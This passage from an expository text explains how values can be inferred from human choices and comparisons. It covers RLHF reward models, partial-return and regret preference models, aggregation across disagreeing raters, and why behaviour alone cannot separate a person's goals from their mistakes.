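where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if they score the same, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. If people rate each pair only once, no pair has a frequency of its own. The reward model has to estimate one from similar pairs.

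As of 2026, comparisons are only one part of training. Leading chatbots go through many rounds, some of which use problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek, for example, trained its R1 model mainly on such problems and added reward models based on preferences in the last stage.

We can add a different constant to the rewards for each prompt without changing any comparison, because people only compare answers to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves this by noting that the constant cancels from every difference. Suppose the answers to one prompt have rewards of 2 and 1, and the answers to another have 12 and 11. People prefer the first answer 73.1 per cent of the time in both cases, so the data don't show that the answer with a reward of 12 is better than the answer with a reward of 2.

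This is harmless for training because the chatbot chooses its answer but not the prompt. The constant works like the potential in the last section. But a developer can't use the scores to find the prompts that the chatbot handles worst, because each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant.

The size of the differences in reward affects training. Developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving away from the original model. Ideally, the trained model's probability of giving an answer with reward r is the original probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the original model gives two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 1. With β = 1, when the trained model gives one of the two, it gives the better answer 73.1 per cent of the time, as often as people preferred it. With β = ½, it does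 so 88.1 per cent of the time. The assumption about noise therefore affects what the chatbot does, as well as how we describe people's preferences.

### Sums of rewards or regret

In this setup the reward applies to a whole answer, so there is no sum over steps. In other cases people compare stretches of behaviour, such as two short clips of a robot. Most researchers assume that people judge a clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. The probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is then σ(partial return 1 − partial return 2).

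Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also care where a clip leads. Suppose every step costs 1 until a vehicle reaches its goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, but most people would surely prefer the first. Knox and colleagues therefore propose that people compare regret, which adds up how much each action falls short of the best one available:

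regret = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)].

Here V\* and Q\* are like V and Q in the last section, but for an agent that always takes the best action. The probability of preferring clip 1 is σ(regret 2 − regret 1).

The two models can disagree about even a single step. Take the two-state world again, where moving from A to B pays nothing at first but is the best plan. Now show people one clip in which the agent stays in A and another in which it moves to B:

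| | Stay in A | Move to B | People who prefer the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 1 | 0 | 27% |
| Regret | 0.8 | 0 | 69% |

The models also differ in what they let an observer identify. If people follow partial return with logistic noise, and the observer can ask about stretches of every length, Skalse and colleagues prove that the comparisons determine the reward of every possible step. The shaped reward for the two-state world gave 9 for moving to B. Under partial return, 99.97 per cent of people with the shaped reward would prefer the move, so this one comparison could distinguish two rewards that behaviour could not. Under regret, the shaped reward again gives 0.8 and 0, so the observer can't learn from regret comparisons what the agent should do if the road is blocked.

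Knox and colleagues are interested in finding the best policy for the original environment. They prove that regret comparisons always identify the set of optimal policies if the observer sees every pair of clips of a given length often enough. Partial return can fail in three ways:

- If people never err, their answers don't show which risks are worth taking. Suppose a safe action pays 0, and a risky one is equally likely to win w or lose 10. People prefer the winning clip to the safe one and the safe one to the losing one whether w is 9 or 11, but the risk is worth taking only if w is 11.
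- If all the clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes no comparison. But if each step pays +1 instead of −1, the vehicle should avoid its goal and keep driving.
- If each clip has only one step, the answers don't depend on the discount factor, so the observer can't learn it.

The second failure doesn't contradict Skalse and colleagues, whose result relies on comparisons between stretches of different lengths.

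### Which model fits people better?

Knox and colleagues tested the models on people recruited online, who watched clips of a delivery van on a grid. The participants first learned the payoffs. For example, most steps cost a dollar, reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep cost 50. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

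| Model | Average loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. (The last column converts each loss into a geometric average.) When Knox and colleagues used the answers to learn a reward, regret led to near-optimal driving more often than partial return with small samples. With large samples, both models did so every time. They had collected some of the data specifically to help partial return, so the comparison was not designed to favor regret.

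*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies what happens when people judge by regret but a developer assumes they judge by partial return. In the two-state world, the developer would infer a reward of −0.8 for staying in A and 0 for moving, up to a shared constant. An agent trained on these rewards behaves well while the road is open but, like the agent with the shaped reward, keeps trying to move if the road is blocked.

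The regret model also assumes that people know which actions are best. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of someone who wants a robot to reach some treasure and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge of a grid reappears on the right, near the treasure. This person prefers clips in which the robot goes left. An observer who uses the regret model and knows that the left edge is a dead end would infer that the person values the robot being there.

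Marklund and Van Roy instead use the bootstrapped return, which adds the person's own estimate of what will follow to the rewards within the clip. The observer estimates the rewards and the person's expectations separately, so the mistaken belief appears in the expectations. Under two axioms, they prove that any reward recovered this way from a complete set of comparisons ranks long-run outcomes correctly, even if the person's beliefs are wrong. The axioms require that the person's long-run preferences come from a reward for each step, and that they judge every clip using one consistent picture of the future. The method also works if people use partial return, since their expectations then don't affect their answers.

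*SP3O* (2026) makes another intermediate assumption, that people understand what would happen if the agent kept following its current policy. This may require less knowledge than recognising the best possible action.

Researchers can also try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed 39 people the partial return of each clip and 43 people its regret, while 42 others saw neither. Each number shifted people's answers towards the corresponding model, although nobody had told them to use it. Training people to calculate partial return or regret also shifted their answers, with ten people in each group. When people then judged clips from a new game, only the training in partial return still had an effect, perhaps because the training in regret had tired people out.

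The answers therefore depend partly on the interface, even when the rewards stay the same. These models differ little for ratings of single chatbot answers, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect the differences to matter more as developers train language models on longer tasks.

### When people disagree

So far the frequencies could have come from one person who sometimes makes mistakes. In practice, developers pool ratings from many people who want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. It could mention the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Suppose the utilities are as follows:

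| | High-income students (80%) | Low-income students (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention the grant | −1 | 10 | 1.2 |
| Leave it out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mentioning the grant gives students higher utility on average, but only 20 per cent of them prefer it. If everyone answers accurately, the reward model learns a reward difference of log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4, and the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

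A better algorithm could not fix this using the comparisons alone. If the grant were worth 2 to low-income students instead of 10, every student would give the same answers, but the average utility of mentioning it would be −0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method based only on such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility. Bradley-Terry can recover it in some cases, such as when people's differences from the average utility are independent and have the same normal distribution for every answer.

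With more than two answers, the reward model doesn't simply follow the majority either. Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. If people compare every pair equally often, the answers win these shares of their comparisons:

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
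| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

B gets the highest score, although most people prefer A to B. Without C, A would have won. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry always ranks options by their average share of wins, a voting rule known as the Borda count. The ranking of A and B can therefore depend on which other answers developers include.

It also gives people a reason to lie. If the 60 per cent pretended to prefer C to B, their favourite, A, would win with an average of 60 per cent, against 40 for B and 50 for C.

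Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input hidden context. It can be a person's income, but also the instructions they received. In one public data set, half of the comparisons are about which answer is more helpful and half are about which is less harmful. The researchers trained reward models on these data and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

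| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

They then trained reward models that estimate a range of possible scores for each answer. These models found more unexplained variation in the combined data than in either half, although nothing in their input indicated that the data had been combined. When the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its range, one version scored the harmful answer higher only 13.4 per cent of the time and still matched people's judgements of helpfulness 66.2 per cent of the time.

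### Recovering the mix of preferences

Instead of a single score for each option, an observer could try to recover how many people hold each ranking. In general this is impossible, even if the observer knows how often people choose each option from every possible set. Here is an example of the kind that Peter Fishburn studied in 1998, with rankings from best to worst:

| | Half of the people | The other half |
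|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | A, B, C, D | B, A, D, C |
| Population 2 | A, B, D, C | B, A, C, D |

Both populations split evenly between A and B and between C and D, and nobody chooses C or D when A or B is available. The choice frequencies are therefore identical for every set of options. In the first population, people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, while in the second they prefer D to C. The observer could tell the populations apart by recording which answers came from the same person, which pooled frequencies don't show.

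The problem disappears if the options are gambles and everyone maximises expected utility, as Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006. Suppose the prizes are 0, 50 and 100 euros, and everyone's utility is scaled to be 0 for nothing and 1 for 100 euros. Someone offered either 50 euros or a gamble that pays 100 euros with probability t, and otherwise nothing, takes the gamble if t is greater than their utility of 50 euros. If 30 per cent take it when t is 0.6 and 80 per cent when t is 0.8, then half of the people have a utility of 50 euros between 0.6 and 0.8. Varying t gives the whole distribution of that utility.

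Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, gives a short proof, for any number of prizes, that choices between gambles determine how the prizes' utilities vary together. Choices between suitable gambles reveal the distribution of every weighted sum of the utilities, which is enough by a standard theorem in probability.

Many people violate expected utility, so Lin asks how far the result extends. It still holds if people are averse to disappointment, meaning that they give extra weight to prizes worth less to them than the gamble as a whole. Weighted expected utility, another modest generalisation, gives each prize its own weight as well as its own utility. The mix of preferences is then unique with three prizes, but not always with four or more. A model can therefore be close to expected utility and have only a few parameters, and still not be identifiable.

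Even a unique mix wouldn't settle the grant example. Gul and Pesendorfer's result describes each person's utility on a scale from their worst prize to their best, so it doesn't show whether the best prize matters more to one person than to another. Averaging these utilities requires a further judgement about how to compare people.

The observer also has to describe the options correctly. *Random Utility with Aggregation* (Liao, Saito and Sandroni, 2026) considers researchers who study breakfast cereals and lump all other breakfasts into one category. If shops in rich areas stock more premium cereals, and people there also have better alternatives to cereal, the category tends to contain better breakfasts where premium cereals are on sale. In the paper's simulations, a logit model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options, sometimes ranked two options wrongly even though neither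 was in the lumped category. Lumping is harmless if the contents of the category don't vary with the other options on offer, or if everyone ranks the options in it next to each other.

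## People who make mistakes: why behaviour alone does not reveal values

Most of the choosers discussed so far picked what they valued most, apart from random noise. Real people also make systematic mistakes. Suppose Carla eats salad at lunch and cake at dinner every day. She may want to eat healthily but lack the willpower in the evening, or she may simply like cake in the evening. An assistant that stocks her kitchen should leave out the cake in the first case and buy it in the second. Watching her eat won't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same meals.

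### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, state this problem in a general form. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's skills, biases and weaknesses. A planner and a reward function are compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. To set aside the problem of limited data, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that haven't come up.

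All of these pairs are compatible with Carla's meals:

| What Carla values | How she plans |
|---|---|
| Salad more than cake | Picks the best option at lunch and the worst at dinner |
| Cake more than salad | Picks the worst option at lunch and the best at dinner |
| Salad more at lunch, cake more at dinner | Always picks the best option |
| Cake more at lunch, salad more at dinner | Always picks the worst option |
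| Both equally | Eats salad at lunch and cake at dinner whatever she values |

The planner in the last row would produce the same meals with any reward function. Behaviour alone therefore never rules out any reward function, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem.

The first two rows have opposite rewards, and so do the next two. To see why, let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

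(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

If a pair fits the behaviour, the pair with both parts reversed fits too. A person who perfectly maximises R therefore acts exactly like one who perfectly minimises −R. The weak axiom excluded the shopper who always bought the worst bundle, but neither it nor any other consistency test can separate these two people, because they make the same choices. Watching them in new environments, which often resolves the ambiguity from potential shaping, doesn't help because their choices agree in every environment.

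This matters most when someone else has to act on the inferred reward. Suppose an assistant must press one of two buttons, one worth 1 to its user and the other −1, and has no idea which is which. Pressing the wrong button loses the user 2 compared with pressing the right one. Flipping a coin loses 1 on average, half of that worst case, and any other rule risks a larger average loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and coauthors to extend this to all environments of the kind they study. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half of the largest possible one. But this is a worst case over all reward functions, including ones that nobody would take seriously.

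### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often have many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether an observer could choose between planner-reward pairs in the same way. They measure the complexity K of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Their argument has four steps:

1. A program for any compatible pair becomes a program for the policy if we add a short instruction to apply p to R. So K(π) is at most K(p, R) plus a small constant.
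2. A program for the policy becomes a program for the last row of the table if we add a planner that ignores its input and a reward that is always zero. It becomes a program for the third row if we add a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for the observed action and 0 for any other. These additions are also short.
3. The degenerate pairs in step 2 are therefore nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair.
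4. Reversing both parts of a pair takes only a short instruction, so (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R).

Whether a program counts as short depends on the language it is written in. We could invent a language in which a single character stands for Carla's true planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, a term with no agreed definition.

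Small differences in length can also matter, because a common way to turn simplicity into probability halves a theory's weight for every extra bit. If "minimise −R" takes ten more bits to write than "maximise R", the observer will think it about a thousand times less likely. So despite Step 4, an observer who prefers simple theories can still dismiss the theory that someone always picks the worst option. But in Carla's case, "best at lunch and worst at dinner" is as long as "worst at lunch and best at dinner", so the observer can't use simplicity to tell whether she values health or cake.

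The four steps also leave open whether the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, partly because real biases are full of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true planner would have to include the size of every such effect. Another reason is that people disagree about what counts as rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument.

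Simplicity would not identify a person's goals even if the shortest program for their behaviour contained goals and a method of pursuing them, which may be roughly how people work. The true pair of goals and method would then be about as simple as the degenerate pairs, so the observer would have no reason to choose it over them. The observer would still have to decide which part of the program was the goal.

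Looking inside the chooser can provide such a reason. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because he has been betting so confidently. The two rewards are exact opposites. If we could read Alice's thoughts as a program, we might see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but we would have to trust that a variable labelled "cards" represented the cards.

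Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about rewards or planners that nobody can deduce from behaviour. People already make such assumptions about each other, and their judgements often agree.

### Mistakes in economics

Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argued in 2008 that choices can reveal mistakes if the observer first assumes something about what people want. Suppose a fair coin has just landed heads four times. Someone can have a ticket that pays 11 euros if the next toss is heads or one that pays 10 euros if it is tails, and takes the second. If they care only about money, this is a mistake, because the first ticket offers a larger prize with the same probability. They probably believe that tails is "due". But the choice isn't a mistake if they simply enjoy seeing tails win, so to call it one the observer must again assume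 state-independence, the assumption that separated beliefs from utility in bets.

In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge welfare without finding a single utility. They record each choice together with its circumstances, such as the time of day or how someone presents the options. They rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the circumstances. This ranking never forms a cycle, because if x ranked above y, y above z and z above x, the person couldn't choose anything when offered all three.

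If Carla never eats a stale sandwich when she could have salad or cake, both rank above the sandwich. Salad and cake stay unranked, because she picks each over the other at some time of day. Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst discard choices that people make when they misunderstand their options. If Carla misreads labels in the evening, the analyst can ignore her dinners and rank salad above cake. The evidence that she misreads them must come from outside her choices, such as from psychology or neuroscience. Even ranking the sandwich last assumes that Carla isn't making a mistake by always avoiding it.

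### Could preference simply be choice?

We could avoid the problem by denying that there is anything behind the choices to get wrong. Samuelson took this view in 1938, and Gul and Pesendorfer defended a modern version in *The Case for Mindless Economics* in 2008. They argue that economists use utility to organise and predict choices, so if two theories predict the same choices in every situation, the difference doesn't matter to economics. On this view, the five rows of Carla's table are five descriptions of the same thing.

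This approach can handle more than it might seem to. In 2001, Gul and Pesendorfer published a theory of temptation based on how people choose between menus. The value of a menu is

max(u + v) − max v,

where u measures how good an option is apart from temptation, v measures how tempting it is, and each maximum is over the options on the menu. Suppose salad has u = 3 and v = 0, while cake has u = 1 and v = 3:

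| Menu for dinner | What Carla eats | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Salad only | Salad | 3 |
| Cake only | Cake | 1 |
| Salad and cake | Cake | 1 |

If Carla can choose in advance which foods to have at home, she will keep cake out of the house. An observer who sees this can learn from her choices alone that cake tempts her. If she would never give up the option of cake, her choices provide no evidence that eating it is a mistake.

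In reply to the choice-based view, Amartya Sen argued that we can't even tell whether choices are consistent without considering the reasons for them. A polite guest takes nothing when only one apple is left, to avoid taking the last one, but takes an apple when there are two. These choices look inconsistent, but the guest isn't confused. We could describe "the last apple" as a different option from "an apple", but this raises the same problem as adding history to the state. We have to decide which differences count, and that requires a view about the guest's reasons. Sen also argued that people sometimes act out of commitment, doing what they think is right even when another option would be better for them.

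Hausman objects that choices reflect beliefs as well as preferences. Romeo drinks poison because he thinks Juliet is dead, and nobody concludes that he prefers death to a life with her. A defender of the choice-based view could answer that Romeo's choice does reveal that he preferred drinking to not drinking. But we can't infer from that preference what he would do if he learned that Juliet was alive. To predict that, we need to know separately what he believes and how he ranks the possible outcomes.

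The choice-based view therefore works well for Lensberg's observer, who wants to predict purchases at new prices and can assume that the shopper knows what is for sale. It is less useful to an assistant that is supposed to do better than Carla does. On this view, her choice of dinners can be a mistake only if it conflicts with another of her choices, and the choices alone don't show which to trust.

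### Specifying the mistake

The most direct way to add a normative assumption is to specify the person's bias in advance. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of an agent on a grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. The agent looks only a few steps ahead, so it sees only the bottom reward and heads for it. An observer who assumes that the agent is rational apart from random noise will conclude that the top reward can't be much larger, but one who knows how far the agent can see won't. In the paper's simulations, biases did much more harm to the observer's inferences when the observer wrongly assumed noisy rationality than when the observer knew about the biases.

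Learning from ratings of chatbot answers requires deciding how much to trust each rating. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticises methods that assign the same reliability to every rating of a question's answers. If the question tends to trigger a bias, these methods give less weight to all of those ratings, including ones from people who avoided the bias. The paper instead lets reliability depend on the response.

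The observer may also be wrong about the person's options or information. If someone takes the stairs because the lift is broken, an observer who thinks it works will infer that they dislike lifts. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that, in the most extreme case, such an error makes the best available choice look like the worst possible one, so the observer infers nearly the opposite of the true reward.

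*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) studies records that leave out something the person could see. For instance, a doctor may withhold a drug because the patient looks frail, although the file doesn't mention frailty. The method searches for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the doctor's decisions look optimal. A large change would suggest that information is missing or that the doctor made a mistake, but the method alone can't distinguish the two.

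### When the model is slightly wrong

No model of a person is exactly right, and Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a small error in the model can make the inferred reward very inaccurate. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same way. If the observer assumes the wrong discount factor, however small the error, the inferred reward can be about 0.5 away from the true one, which means the two are nearly unrelated. The same is true if the observer is slightly wrong about how actions change the state.

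We can see how this happens in the two-state world, where the agent's discount factor is 0.9. Suppose the observer thinks it is 0.89. Both rewards in this table then fit the agent's behaviour perfectly, the first with a discount factor of 0.9 and the second with 0.89:

| Action | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 1.19 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | 178.20 |
| Stay in B | 2 | −19.80 |
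| Move from B to A | 0 | −199.81 |

The agent's best plan is to move from A to B and stay there. With a discount factor of 0.89, this plan is still optimal under the inferred reward. But with a factor of 0.9, it is worth almost nothing under that reward, while staying in A forever is worth about 11.9. An assistant that uses the inferred reward with the agent's real discount factor would therefore keep the agent in A.

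The inferred reward in this example is strange, and the observer could have avoided it. Another reward fits equally well with a factor of 0.89. It gives 1.19 for staying in A, 0.20 for moving to B, 2.20 for staying there and 0.19 for moving back, and it leads to the right plan with either factor. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid their negative results, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward. They also note that a wrong assumption about the amount of random noise does not harm the ranking of policies.

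Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also find a bad worst case when actions can vary continuously. For any set of observed actions, they can construct a person who differs very little from the observer's model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. But this person must deviate from the model at exactly the observed actions, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

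Hong and colleagues then prove that, under a condition called strong log-concavity, the average squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. The condition means roughly that once a higher reward has made an action less attractive, raising the reward further can't make it attractive again. They also assume that only one reward fits the data best, which rules out the kind of ambiguity in the table above. Much of their disagreement with Skalse and Abate comes from this assumption, which Skalse and Abate say fails in most real cases.

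Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made their model of the players more accurate, the error in the inferred reward shrank, and small errors in the model never made the inferred reward badly wrong.

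*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similarly mild conclusion by limiting the mistakes a person can make. It assumes that some reward close to the true one explains what the person does in every environment. The learned reward then works about as well in a new environment as the person would, apart from the usual estimation error. The assumption covers someone who slightly misunderstands the task, or who is more random than the observer thinks. It wouldn't cover Carla if she values health far above cake, because no reward close to her true one explains her dinners.

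### Learning the mistakes from known goals

An observer who already knows what people want in some tasks can study how they go about getting it. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) collect behaviour from tasks with known rewards and train a model to predict the reward from the behaviour, without describing the planner. They prove that, with enough data, this gives the best possible guess about the reward. Their method came close to the maximum score on an existing test with biased behaviour. On simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed.

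The guarantee requires people to behave the same way in new tasks as in the training tasks. A researcher can pay people to land a spacecraft in a particular place in a game, and so be fairly sure of their goal. It is much harder to find a task in which we already know how much someone values their health compared with cake. If we apply a planner learned from the game to choices about food, we assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes in both.

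Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, need less information about how people go wrong. For each person, the observer states an upper limit on how far their behaviour falls short of the best possible, then keeps only the rewards consistent with all these limits. Kim and colleagues prove that several imperfect people can together reveal which rewards would make the best policy optimal, even if none of them comes close to it, provided their behaviour covers enough different possibilities. A reward that is the same for every action still passes, so the observer needs a further rule to exclude it. The stated limits must also be correct, which behaviour alone can't show.

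### What people notice

Someone may choose badly because they never noticed the best option. Cheung, Lin and Sheu (2026), in *Revealed Attentional Interference*, point out that if attention can vary without limit, any choice frequencies fit any preference. We need only suppose that people notice a single option each time, and notice each option as often as they choose it.

Cheung and colleagues infer more about preferences by using information about what people were shown. Suppose a shop displays people's favourite product 80 per cent of the time, but they buy it only 20 per cent of the time. Anyone who noticed the product would have bought it, so at most a quarter of the displays caught their attention. Showing that the displays had any effect requires a further assumption about how attention works when a product is not displayed. With that assumption, the method could reject many wrong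 preference orderings in simulations.

With a more structured model, an observer can infer how attention varies between people. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (Kops, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) generalises a model in which everyone ranks the options in the same known way, but some people consider more options than others. Suppose there are three options, and which ones people consider is random if they consider only one or two. If 70 per cent choose the best option, 20 per cent the second and 10 per cent the worst, then 30 per cent of people consider one option, 30 per cent consider two and 40 per cent consider all three. The observer can infer these planners only because they already know people's values, given here by the shared ranking.

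*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies a similar idea to behaviour over many steps. It assumes that people plan using a simplified picture of their situation, and estimates which simplifications best explain what they do. According to the paper, this is possible in principle with an accurate model and enough data, but it is unclear how much data the method needs in practice.

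### People who are still learning

People may also choose badly because they haven't yet found out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from someone who improves over time in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. An observer who assumes only that the person's average loss from bad choices eventually disappears can learn which action is best but not how good the others are. For example, someone who soon settles on thrillers may find comedies almost as good or much worse. If the person instead comes to choose better options more often, with a known amount of randomness, the observer can estimate the rewards from how often each option is chosen, and the early mistakes matter less and less.

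Some people never learn from their choices because they misread the results. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider a person who tries two options that succeed 80 and 50 per cent of the time but overlooks half of the successes. This person acts exactly like someone who sees every success but whose options succeed 40 and 25 per cent of the time. An observer who sees only actions can't tell the two people apart, however long the observation lasts.

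Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the person already believes. Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can detect it by making a person's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on the option, while a strongly biased one explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. This test doesn't work on the person who overlooks successes, since they notice every failure. It also requires the observer to interfere with people's lives, and Biechy and colleagues leave open whether passive observation could detect confirmation bias.

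### Asking people

The assistant could also ask Carla whether she wants cake in the house. Her answer would be useful, but it is behaviour too, so we need to assume that it reflects her values better than her dinners do. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

Economists have long been wary of what people say they would do, because it often differs from what they do. Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, use stated choices without assuming they are accurate. Suppose one job-seeker reports a 90 per cent chance of taking a job at any wage, while another reports 90 per cent at a high wage and 10 per cent at a low one. Both may exaggerate, but their answers still show that they differ in how much they care about pay. Méango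 and colleagues use such differences to compare similar people when analysing real choices. They assume that the traits that affect people's circumstances as well as their decisions also show up in their answers.

They applied this to an American survey that in 2016 asked people under 65 how likely they were to be working in two years if their health was good, and how likely if it was bad. In 2018 the survey recorded their actual health and whether they were working. According to the 2016 answers, poor health raises the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Actual choices showed a smaller effect, and combining the two sources gave results close to those from actual choices alone. If the assumption about traits holds, the gap comes mainly from people misjudging or misreporting what they would do.

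The method estimates what people would do if their health changed, but it doesn't show whether those who stopped working were right to do so. It treats someone who retires too early because they misunderstand their pension the same as someone who retires because they value their free time.
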